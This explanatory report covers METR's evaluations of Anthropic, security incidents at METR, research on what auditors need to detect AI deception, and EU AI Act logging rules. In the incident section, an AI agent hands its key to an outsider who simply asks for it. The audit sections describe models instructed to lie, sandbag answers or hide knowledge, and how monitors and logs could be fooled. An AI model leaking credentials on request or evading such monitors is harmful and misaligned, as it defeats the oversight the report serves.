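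On October 20, METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic had argued that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

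The examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report clearly mattered, unlike the five passages in March. The examples led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR could tell readers this but could not show them the examples.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, depended even more on hidden evidence. METR staff spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. They saw data on training and computing power, test results for unreleased models, and forecasts for future ones, and they interviewed employees.

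The evaluators estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI, but this share is very uncertain. On a simple reading, if progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2, it would have risen to only about 1.2 without AI.

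METR calculated a speed-up of 1.9 times, compared with the 1.7 times Anthropic had reported in its documentation for an earlier model, Haiku 5.5. Anthropic based its figure on its own index of benchmark results, and METR's was higher because it included newer, unreleased models. The gap is small compared with the 95% confidence interval for METR's figure, 1.5 to 2.8. But Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the results from public models alone could also be explained by a one-time jump with no lasting change in the pace of progress. In his view, the unreleased models rule that out.

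Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this report, a much broader right than in the October agreement, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful for its conclusions. METR could freely state its overall conclusions about risk. According to the redaction statement, reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR could also disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on them. METR added a table of the important evidence, showing which parts it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they hid.

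The material that Anthropic removed included the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR reported seeing no evidence of a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. But it said that its understanding of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the assessment and that it was not confident in this conclusion. A second opinion would be especially useful here, but outsiders can't give one without the analysis.

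Some weaker evidence was made public. In informal polls on the company's internal chat, employees using the most capable model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. The Indian Express still listed it among the key findings, which illustrates how public discussion tends to rely on weaker evidence when the best evidence is secret.

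METR compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one understated the acceleration of AI development overall, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

### Anthropic's reasons and METR's position

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, defended the November redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that information about what drives the speed-up is commercially sensitive, and that publishing it "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers that METR worries about worse. He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, and said that Anthropic would keep reviewing the trade-off.

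METR had already acknowledged in the report that the public has to rely on its judgment much more than would be ideal for questions this important. It added that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's are unsure how to make sense of it as a whole. Readers could more easily accept METR's word if the evidence clearly supported one interpretation.

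McCandlish's argument about a roadmap is a persuasive reason not to publish the details of training methods, but a much weaker reason to limit the evidence to one evaluator. A second organization under the same duty of confidentiality could read the removed material and say whether it agrees with METR, without competitors learning anything more. Several of OpenAI's four assessors could check one another this way if their agreed scopes overlapped.

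Some indirect evidence suggests that METR based its judgment on the data. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Readers can't examine the data, but they know it changed the minds of people who were initially doubtful.

McCandlish said that the November assessment began well before the arrangement for resident evaluators and is separate from it. It is unclear whether Anthropic could have required the same redactions under the October terms. A description of what speeds up research isn't customer data or legal advice, and only some of it would count as model architecture. Either the full list of categories includes more than the examples in the press, or Anthropic would have to redact much less next time.

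The companies also choose their evaluators, and experts told Reuters that this raises doubts about independence. METR says on its website that it takes no payment from AI companies and no donations from employees of the leading ones. It is funded by donations and a small contract with the European AI Office, and it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it uses large amounts of free computing from the companies it evaluates, which would be expensive to replace. Relying on companies for access is probably a bigger threat to its independence than money, since a company that dislikes its findings could invite another evaluator.

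### What evaluators have to keep secret

An evaluator with several clients holds confidential information from competing companies. In METR's pilot study of early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models (METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026)). METR stated that, except where noted, none of the four had removed anything important to its conclusions.

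METR (2026) sorts the information it holds into six levels of confidentiality. Staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", even when everyone in the conversation knows which model it is. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs. METR's confidentiality policy also warns about less obvious leaks, such as sensitive information in a meeting title, which a room-booking screen may display. Even confirming that METR has no access to a model can reveal information, because it narrows down the possibilities.

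These rules also limit what METR's staff can say in public. They may use only public information when commenting on a company. Outside official statements, they should avoid saying, for example, that no company has anything close to a certain ability, because an insider who says this reveals what several companies have not built. The restriction is sensible, but it often prevents the best-informed people from correcting false claims in public debate.

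### Two break-in attempts at METR

In the first incident, in March 2026, the stolen key came from a program that a researcher had put on a personal rented server. METR thinks the attacker found the server by searching lists of new websites for words related to AI. The attacker asked an AI agent running there for its key, and the agent revealed it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of computing.

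METR failed to notice partly because its staff were used to heavy use and odd error messages from large tests. Not every user of its dashboard could see the requests that the AI company had refused for exceeding the rate limit. The company also supplied the computing for free, so METR never got a bill, and the key had no spending limit.

In May, METR got a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to gain access to advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to search for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent phishing messages to staff. Around the same time, METR's public website for viewing transcripts had a flaw that let outsiders query unpublished data. METR intended the database to hold only results from public models, but someone had mistakenly added some sensitive material.

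An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it for a reward. The hackers had tried the same entry point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the flaw. METR had taken the entry point offline at the start of the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the flaw.

METR responded by separating its public websites from its internal systems, hiring a head of security, and logging more database activity. It also clarified and expanded its rules about putting its keys or data on machines it doesn't control, and set up a formal security review for researchers who want to put programs online.

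### Copies or reading on site

METR's categories for its data show what a more successful thief could have taken:

| Category | Examples | What a thief would gain |
|---|---|---|
| Published | Released test results | Nothing |
| General access | Keys to public models, unpublished results on them | Free computing |
| Sensitive access | Keys to unreleased models, or transcripts with hidden reasoning | Use of models without normal safeguards, or a view of how they think |
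| Highly sensitive | Architecture, training methods, release dates, internal incidents | Trade secrets |

The March thief accessed material in the second category. The May flaw could have exposed some third-category transcripts, because they were in a database meant to hold nothing above the second category. The security of an evaluator that keeps copies therefore depends on storing every file in the right place, as well as on access controls.

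Each further evaluator with copies adds to the risk. Suppose that each has a 5% chance of a serious breach in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With four evaluators, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − 0.95<sup>4</sup> ≈ 0.19

or almost one in five. If the evaluators read the data on site instead, a thief has to break into the AI company, which is a risk the company already runs.

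Evaluators who read data on site still add security risk. Anthropic has given six METR employees accounts on its internal systems, and an attacker who took over one of these accounts could see much of what Anthropic's risk assessment staff see. But Anthropic issues the laptops, so it can control their security. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests limiting each evaluator's access to what the work requires and watching for misuse.

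Notes and drafts need as much protection as the data. The unredacted version of the November assessment condenses 11 weeks of Anthropic's most sensitive information into one document, with an expert explanation of what it means. It would probably be more useful to a competitor than a million pages of raw logs. Evaluators should write such drafts on the company's machines and take home only the redacted version.

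Evaluators sometimes want copies of records so that the company can't quietly change them later. Keeping only hashes, the short fingerprints used in the proposed network taps, would solve this at almost no risk. A common type of hash is 32 bytes, so hashes of all 1,300 transcripts from the August investigation would fit in about 42 kilobytes. If the company later produced an altered transcript, its hash would not match the one the evaluator kept, and a thief who stole the hashes would learn practically nothing about the agents. Evaluators would still need to reread the transcripts to answer new questions, but those who work in the company's offices for months can do that at any time.

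## How much access, data and computing power an audit needs

METR's employees at Anthropic see roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see, but most outside auditors see far less, and negotiations with companies tend to be about access alone. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far an auditor can make up for limited access with more data or computing power. The answer depended on what the auditor was testing for. More queries were enough to measure a classifier's bias, but no number of queries exposed a company that swapped its model's answers. For detecting lies, matching the benefit of seeing one internal layer took, on average, more than thirty times as much data. The experiments did not cover logs or hardware readings, so applying the results to telemetry takes some judgment.

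### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer turns the numbers it receives into a new list of numbers, called a hidden state, and the last layer produces the output. In a language model, the output is a probability for every word fragment that could come next.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish three depths of access:

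- **Black-box:** the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, much as a customer does. The company may also provide the model's written reasoning or a version without safety training.
- **Grey-box:** the auditor also gets some internal information, such as the probabilities of word fragments or the hidden states of certain layers, and may be able to train the model further on its own examples.
- **White-box:** the auditor can examine and change every hidden state, and can see gradients, which show how a small change inside the model would affect its output.

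*Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) adds "de facto white-box" access, in which the auditor can run any analysis on the model, including its internals, but can't copy its weights.

The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is not standard. Charnock and colleagues count written reasoning as black-box access, while Brundage and colleagues count it as grey-box in their glossary. A contract that promises grey-box access should list exactly what the auditor will get.

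Companies have reasons to resist giving evaluators more access. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator may be able to work out a model's size and parts of its architecture from its output probabilities. With gradients and hidden states, an evaluator might also recover some of the weights. They think companies can manage most of this risk by keeping the model on their own servers and letting evaluators analyze it through a controlled interface.

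### How the experiment works

Goyal and colleagues chose audit questions to which they already knew the answers, and trained small neural networks, called probes, to play the auditor. They varied three resources:

- **access**, from the model's output alone to all of its hidden layers
- **data**, the number of queries or transcripts
- **computing power**, which they measured by the size of the probe.

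Researchers trained probes for every combination of access, data and computing power, 64 times each with different random choices, and tested them on held-out examples. They then drew curves through the combinations that gave equally good results, like contour lines on a map. If less access is needed as data increases along a curve, an auditor can trade one for the other. If the curve runs parallel to the data axis, more data makes no difference.

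### Measuring bias

In the first task, the auditor estimates a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. If a lending model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from the other, the gap is 0.15.

Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data. They rewarded some for treating the two groups differently and penalized others for it, so the gap in treatment varied widely between classifiers. The probe estimated each classifier's gap from 4 to 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses to them.

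For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, raising the number of queries from 4 to 100 cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Using larger probes cut it by 0.02 to 0.10. Access to the hidden layers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03, because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor already has.

Ordinary statistics point the same way. If an auditor simply compares the approval rates of two groups, with m queries in each, the standard error of the gap is at most

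√(0.25/m + 0.25/m) = √(0.5/m)

When two groups' rates are both near 50%, the standard error of the difference between them is 0.10 with 50 queries per group, which is too large to detect most gaps. With 1,000 queries per group, it is about 0.02. An auditor with an ordinary customer account could run that many queries unless the company limits them.

### Catching swapped answers

The second task tests whether an auditor can catch a company that cheats by returning the model's response to a different input from the one the auditor sent. The auditor uses the probe to judge whether the response is genuine.

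Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 small classifiers for this task. For each query, a hypothetical cheater looked for a similar input that gave the opposite prediction with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

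| Added to what the auditor sees | Average gain in AUROC |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no prediction only | None, about 0.50 in total |
| Raw score behind the prediction | 0.08 |
| Last hidden layer | 0.06 |
| Middle hidden layer | Almost nothing |
| First hidden layer | 0.05 |

Probes that saw only the prediction did no better than guessing, however many queries they had. With deeper access, more queries helped, up to about 100 per model. The first hidden layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and still carries traces of what the model actually received. The gains are averages that include auditors with a single query, so a well-equipped auditor would do better than the sum of the gains suggests.

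The access an audit needs also depends on how careful the cheat is. In an earlier version, the cheat used the nearest input with the opposite prediction. Such inputs lie close to the classifier's dividing line, so their raw scores were near zero, and an auditor could detect the cheating almost perfectly from the scores alone.

In both versions, the company passed on the real internal numbers from the other input. Goyal and colleagues expect inventing consistent numbers for many layers to be harder than changing one output, but they didn't test this. An operator who forges GPU readings faces a similar problem if the auditor can compare them with job schedules and electricity use.

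### Detecting lies

The third task uses four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion weights: Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. The transcripts come from a public dataset, Liars' Bench. In each transcript, a user asks whether a short statement is true, for example that Bishkek is the name of a city. A separate instruction tells the model to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model followed an instruction to deceive and misjudged a statement that it otherwise judges correctly. The probe receives the question and the reply but not the instruction.

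The table gives the average AUROC across the four models for the largest probes.

| What the auditor sees | 100 transcripts | 1,000 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the reply | 0.698 | 0.829 | 0.863 |
| Text and a summary of word probabilities | 0.727 | 0.871 | 0.904 |
| The above and the hidden layer nearest the output | 0.924 | 0.974 | 0.981 |
| The above and five deeper layers | 0.941 | 0.988 | 0.993 |

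Access to one hidden layer gives the auditor most of the benefit, and five more add very little. A company that refuses full white-box access could therefore offer a single layer with almost no loss in the quality of this audit.

Making the probe 25 times larger improved AUROC by at most 0.035 when the auditor had 3,000 transcripts. Rerunning the transcripts through all four models to collect their hidden states took only 2.4 hours of GPU time.

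### A trade between data and access

Suppose a company offers an auditor a choice between 3,000 transcripts with word probabilities and 100 transcripts with word probabilities and one hidden layer. On average, the auditor should take the 100, since they give an AUROC of 0.924 against 0.904. But the exchange rate varies a great deal from model to model:

| Model | AUROC with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer | Transcripts needed to match it with word probabilities alone |
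|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.849 | About 1,000, which give 0.856 |
| Gemma | 0.930 | About 3,000, which give 0.932 |
| Llama | 0.936 | More than 3,000, which give 0.915 |
| Qwen | 0.983 | Far more than 3,000, which give 0.884 |

On Mistral, access to one hidden layer helps about as much as having ten times as much data, while on Qwen extra data may never make up for lacking that access. An auditor can't know this trade-off in advance for a model that nobody has tested this way. Even with text alone and 3,000 transcripts, results with a small probe ranged from about 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so a rule based on one model could require too much or too little for another.

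The experiment probably understates the value of data. Each model's training transcripts covered only about 300 different statements, and by 3,000 transcripts the auditor had seen them all. Further transcripts repeated those statements with different wording or instructions. A real auditor with 3,000 varied transcripts might do better.

The two offers also put different people at risk. If the transcripts come from real users, the first offer exposes thirty times as much of their private text (3,000 transcripts instead of 100), and users bear much of that risk. The second offer includes the hidden layer, which exposes more about the company's model, and the company bears that risk. Because users take no part in the negotiation, the company and the auditor could easily settle on the option that is worse for users.

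### Lies of a new kind

Goyal and colleagues then tested the same probes on lies the probes had not been trained on. The model denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question in one setting, chose the wrong option in a multiple-choice test in another, and misdescribed its own character in a third.

Probes given all the data and every layer had an average AUROC of 0.99 on familiar lies but only 0.67 on new ones. On wrong multiple-choice answers, AUROC was 0.49 for Llama and 0.47 for Mistral, no better than chance. More data sometimes lowered the score. For probes with every layer, the average on new lies fell from 0.70 with 300 transcripts to 0.67 with 3,000, perhaps because the probes had learned details specific to the original setting.

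An auditor who tests a lie detector only on the kind of lie it was trained on will be badly overconfident in it. The same caution applies to classifiers that use GPU readings to detect disguised training.

### Limits of the experiment

The published layer sizes of the classifiers in the first two tasks imply only 865 parameters each. The largest probe, with 200,000 parameters per layer of access, was therefore more than 200 times the size of the model it audited. Commercial models are much larger than the probes used to audit them, so the results on swapped answers in particular may not carry over to a model with billions of parameters.

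A probe is also a narrow stand-in for an auditor. It can't interview staff, follow a lead or choose its next query based on the last answer. Goyal and colleagues note that a better method might achieve more with the same resources, so their results are lower limits in that sense. But their curves plot the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how well a typical auditor would do. The lie-detection figures above are averages over the 64 runs.

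Auditors need computing power for more than probes. The investigators of the OpenAI agents needed it mainly to have AI read transcripts that people had no time to read, and evaluators such as METR need it to run long tests.

The experiments didn't include any telemetry, which is their largest gap for an auditor who works with it. Goyal and colleagues say that others could extend their method to deployment logs, internal documents, training data and the length of an audit. Extending it to GPU readings would be straightforward, because researchers can run known jobs and vary the sampling rate, the number of GPUs and the size of the classifier. Agent logs would be harder, because the method needs correct labels. Liars' Bench established what each model would normally answer before labelling a reply a lie, but nobody has such labels for a company's real logs.

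### Two scales of access

Earlier proposals match access to the confidence an audit is supposed to provide. Brundage and colleagues give these details of their four assurance levels, with rough and very uncertain costs:

| Level | Time and cost | Telemetry the auditor gets | What the auditor should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months, $300,000–600,000 | Outputs and written reasoning | Glaring failures in one system |
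| 2, moderate | Months, $1 million or more | Samples of training and testing logs, and records of how the company allocates computing power | Sloppy practice and cherry-picked results in the areas sampled |
| 3, high | Several years, perhaps several million dollars a year | Detailed logs and compute accounting with cryptographic proof of origin | Most concealment, including major hidden training runs |
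| 4, very high | Continuous, perhaps several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs from all infrastructure, and attestation by the hardware | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs |

They recommend level 1 as a minimum for companies with the most capable models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leaders among them. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 in late 2027, if significant investment began soon. They also propose that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against the company.

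Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access for testing dangerous abilities, such as helping to make weapons. Level 1 gives testers black-box access and basic information, and suits minor updates. Level 2 adds grey-box access and details of the company's own tests, and suits a model much more capable than its predecessor. Level 3 gives white-box access, full internal reports and transcripts of attempts to break the model's safeguards. They suggest Level 3 when the decision to release a model depends on the test results.

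The first two levels allow at least 20 business days and the third allows more, in line with the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. In practice, outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

Charnock and colleagues consider a different set of aspects of access from Goyal and colleagues: depth of access to the model, information about it, and time. They say these "do not appear to be substitutable". For example, an auditor with black-box access may never find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, even with the full training data and a description of the model. The swapped-answer experiment supports this, since queries alone were useless there. Charnock and colleagues also accept that deeper access can partly compensate for a short deadline, because word probabilities give more precise results from fewer queries. They therefore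 disagree with Goyal and colleagues mostly about how often one aspect can make up for another, and the bias task shows that it sometimes can.

A weakness of both scales is that each step up adds several kinds of access at once, although the experiments show that an auditor measuring bias may need only more queries. Both papers allow for this. Charnock and colleagues call their list a menu, and Brundage and colleagues say that access should depend on the audit.

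The assurance levels also cover whether the evidence is genuine, which the experiments mostly leave out. For telemetry, authenticity often matters more than the amount of evidence.

### Which telemetry for which claim

The table applies these ideas to eight claims a company might make. "Evidence" means an experiment or a real investigation has tested the method. "Judgment" means the row is a reasoned proposal that nobody has tested on a frontier AI company.

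| Claim | Least data that could support it | Risk of releasing that data | Safer form | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These GPUs did no training | Nine basic GPU readings a second, protected from forgery | Shows competitors when the company trains | A program on site classifies the readings and reports only a label | Evidence for the readings, judgment for the safer form |
| No training run exceeded the declared size | Job schedules, a full list of GPUs and electricity totals | Reveals research plans and cluster sizes | Monthly totals, with random entries checked on site | Judgment |
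| The monitor covered every agent run | Run numbers and times from the monitor and from the job scheduler | Shows how much the company uses agents | Coded run numbers, the same in both lists | Judgment |
| The agent transcripts are complete | A random sample from a second log, traced to the transcripts | May contain trade secrets or security flaws | The auditor traces the sample on site | Evidence, from the OpenAI investigation |
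| The monitor catches most serious misbehavior | Alerts and transcripts for a sample of runs | Exposes private text and ways around the safeguards | Planted incidents and a count of those caught | Judgment |
| Few users ask about a given topic | Number of conversations on the topic | Can point to a small group of people | Counts with a minimum group size and random noise | Evidence, for common topics only |
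| The model rarely lies | Replies and one hidden layer for at least 100 labeled examples | Gives clues to the model's design | A short numerical summary of each hidden state | Evidence for familiar lies, judgment for the safer form |
| The company released the model that auditors tested | Hashes of both sets of weights | Almost none | A hardware-signed report of which model is running | Judgment |

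Nine readings a second is the lowest rate anyone has shown to be enough to detect training, though a lower rate might also work. The auditor also needs the GPU list from the second row.

For the lie-detection row, Goyal and colleagues already used a safer form of data. They averaged each hidden state over the reply and compressed it to 256 numbers. A 20-fragment reply from Llama produces 20 × 8,192 = 163,840 numbers in one layer, so the compressed version is 640 times smaller. In a check with a simpler detector, one hidden layer and 3,000 transcripts, compression lowered AUROC from 0.994 to 0.971 on Mistral and by less than 0.01 on the other three models. But they compressed the data to suit small probes, not to protect secrets, and didn't test what an attacker could learn from it. The auditor would also have to trust the company to compute the compressed numbers honestly.

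The rows on agent logs follow a rule in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026), which lists the minimum evidence for six common claims. To check that a company logs every external action, the auditor compares the log with a second record, as in the OpenAI investigation, but that record has to be independent and the auditor has to look for actions missing from either one. Suppose the log lists 1,000 actions, a separate network gateway lists 1,020, and 990 appear in both. The totals differ by only 20, but 30 actions are missing from the log and 10 are missing from the gateway's record.

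To check human approval, the auditor needs a record of permission that covers each action and its details and was valid when the action was taken. This record can't show whether the person understood what they were approving.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) calls an audit based on an agent system's self-reported logs "a narrative, not evidence". It also acknowledges that stronger evidence would require companies to store more records for longer, some containing personal data. It proposes making only the important records tamper-evident. For a monitoring claim, those might be run numbers, start and end times and alerts, but not the text of every conversation.

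Some technical groundwork exists for the last row. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) includes a cryptographic check that the model a company tested for safety is the one it deployed. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) designs a way for outsiders to confirm that a public agency's AI assessed a grant application using the approved model, scoring rules and prompt, without seeing the model. Protected hardware signs a bundle containing hashes of the application and the AI's output, and the agency adds the bundle to a log in which any later deletion or change is detectable.

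Auditors can start with the safer form and ask for more detail only where something doesn't match. In the gateway example, the auditor would need the details of the 30 unlogged actions and the 10 unexplained entries. The other 990 entries could stay private unless the auditor also wanted to check their contents.

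## What the EU AI Act requires to be logged and who may see it

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to keep certain records and gives public authorities a right to obtain them, whereas METR and other outside evaluators see company records because the companies agreed to show them. Software that ranks job applicants, for example, must log events automatically, and companies must normally keep the logs for at least six months. The EU postponed these duties in 2026, so the first begin in December 2027. The Act's powers over developers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, already apply. Regulators could use these powers to ask for telemetry from a training cluster, but the Act doesn't require anyone to keep that telemetry.

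### Which rules apply when

The Act's heaviest duties apply to two groups of "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including hiring, exam grading, credit scoring and remote biometric identification. Annex I covers AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as lifts, toys and medical devices. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. A deployer uses the system, as an employer uses hiring software.

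The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amended the Act in July, postponed the high-risk duties by 16 months for Annex III uses and by a year for Annex I products. According to its preamble, technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up their supervision. The table gives the current dates, taken from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the whole Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke.

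| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Confidentiality duties on authorities (Article 78) | August 2, 2025 |
| Duties of general-purpose model developers | August 2, 2025, or August 2, 2027 for models already on the market |
| Information requests, evaluations and fines for those developers | August 2, 2026 |
| Logging and retention for Annex III uses, such as hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| Logging and retention for Annex I products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |

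The logging rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market when they start only if its design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even without such a change. The European Commission can also limit the provider's logging duties for some Annex I products where product law already gives at least equal protection.

### What the logs must contain

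Under Article 12, a high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The recorded events must help people notice when the system may be dangerous or has changed substantially, help the provider track its performance after sale, and help the deployer monitor its use.

The Act lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who checked the result. For a hiring system, the provider has to decide what to record based on the Act's three purposes for logging. A log of scores and times might satisfy those purposes without showing whether a recruiter looked at an application.

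Article 12 doesn't require signatures or any other protection against tampering. An authority that receives a log therefore relies on a record kept by the company under investigation, and fines are the main deterrent against altering it. A company that fails to keep required logs risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The limit for giving an authority misleading information is €7.5 million or 1%. The higher of the two figures applies to large companies and the lower to small ones.

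Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless another law, particularly on data protection, sets a different period. Providers must keep technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market. An authority investigating an old decision may therefore have the system's documentation but not the logs from when the decision was made.

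### What authorities can obtain, and what they owe in return

Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check products on sale. They can obtain a provider's logs by sending a request with reasons. *Article 74*, as published online by the European Commission, also gives them full access to the documentation and to the system's training and testing data, as far as their work requires. They may use remote tools, so they need not always take copies.

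An authority can get source code only if it needs the code to judge whether the system meets the high-risk requirements, and only after testing or auditing with the available data and documents has proved insufficient. These conditions don't apply to training data, which for a hiring system may describe thousands of past applicants. The conditions therefore protect companies' secrets more than applicants' privacy, though data protection law still covers the applicants.

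Article 78 sets limits on the authorities themselves:

- They may request only data that is strictly necessary to assess the risk and exercise their powers.
- They must protect trade secrets and other confidential information.
- They must have adequate cybersecurity, and delete the data once they no longer need it for the purpose for which they obtained it.

These duties reduce the risk that METR's security incidents illustrated, because a thief can't steal data that an authority never collected or has deleted. The deletion requirement is more precise than the cybersecurity requirement, which sets no technical standard.

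The Act restricts access further when police, immigration or asylum authorities develop their own high-risk systems for biometrics, law enforcement or border control. The technical documentation stays on their premises, and only inspectors with the right security clearance may see it or obtain a copy. AI companies cannot insist on these restrictions, though a regulator could choose to inspect sensitive material on site.

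### A complaint about a hiring system

Suppose a software company starts selling a system that ranks job applicants in January 2028, and an employer uses it to reject a woman on March 1. She suspects discrimination and complains to the national authority on June 1, as the Act allows anyone to do. She can also ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision, but the Act gives her no right to the logs.

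| Record | Who probably holds it | Minimum period | What needs protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event logs | The software company if it hosts the system, otherwise the employer | Six months | Applicants' personal data |
| Technical documentation | Software company | Ten years | Trade secrets |
| Training and test data | Software company | None in the retention articles | Past applicants' personal data |
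| Source code | Software company | None in the retention articles | Trade secrets |

If the software company uses another developer's language model under zero-retention terms, that developer may have no record of the application at all.

The software company could argue that its product only does minor preparatory work and so isn't high-risk. The authority can check this claim, and can fine a provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules.

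A company may delete logs before an authority requests them. If the retention period is six months, the company can delete an entry from March 1 at the start of September. An authority that received a complaint on June 1 and took four months to act might find nothing. It could argue that six months is too short for hiring, where disputes often surface late, but the entry would still be gone. The amended Act lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, order a company to retain data for an investigation. The Act lists this as an addition to the usual powers of a national authority, so the safest course for a national authority is to request the logs as soon as a complaint arrives.

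If the software company had also developed the general-purpose model behind the system, the AI Office would deal with that company, while the national authority would normally still deal with the employer. If a different company had developed the model and the national authority couldn't get the information it needed, the AI Office would have 30 days to supply what it considered relevant.

*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns that mid-sized companies usually have retention policies but often can't prove that the policies cover a particular AI system or that anyone knows how to retrieve its logs.

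The complainant's own entry would provide little evidence about discrimination, so the authority also needs other applicants' results, and enough of them to distinguish a real gap from chance. If the system shortlisted 12% of 1,000 women and 18% of 1,000 men, the gap would be almost four standard errors, which chance would rarely produce. With only 50 women and 50 men, the same gap would be less than one standard error. The strictly necessary data can therefore cover many people with few details about each. Coded applicant numbers, sex, scores and outcomes would be enough for this test, without names or résumés. The authority would then have to check whether differences in qualifications explain the gap.

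The authority could also submit pairs of invented applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the scores differ consistently, it has strong evidence that the name affects the score, without seeing the source code. A public body that enforces equality law can ask the authority for the records it needs, under the same confidentiality rules.

### Developers of general-purpose models

The Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models through the AI Office. The developers' duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not demand information or access to models until a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

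Under Article 91, the Commission can request the documentation the Act requires a developer to prepare, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. In each request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it wants and set a deadline. It may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, which could settle the matter informally.

Article 92 lets the AI Office evaluate the model itself when the information it requested is not enough to judge compliance, or when it is investigating a systemic risk, meaning a risk from the most advanced models that could affect the EU as a whole. The office can ask for access to the model, including its source code, through an online interface or other technical means, and the Commission can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of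 its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These experts wouldn't depend on the developer's goodwill, unlike the evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI invite in. But Article 78 binds them to confidentiality, so the public might learn less from them than from METR.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to a summary in *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, companies that sign must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models and must give them adequate access. This can include access to the model's hidden states, gradients, the scores behind its word probabilities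 and its written reasoning, which can amount to what Charnock and colleagues call white-box access.

Signatories don't need outside evaluators if a model is demonstrably as safe as one already assessed, or if they can't find any evaluators after reasonable efforts. The second exception could become a loophole, because a company that offers poor terms or too little time will find fewer willing evaluators. Evaluators must follow strict security and confidentiality rules.

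### Does anything reach the training cluster?

The logging articles cover systems in use. For training, the Act's closest equivalent to telemetry is in Annex XI, which sets out what developers of general-purpose models must document. This includes the computing used in training, such as the number of arithmetic operations, along with the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers report these as totals, and Annex XI doesn't require the underlying logs.

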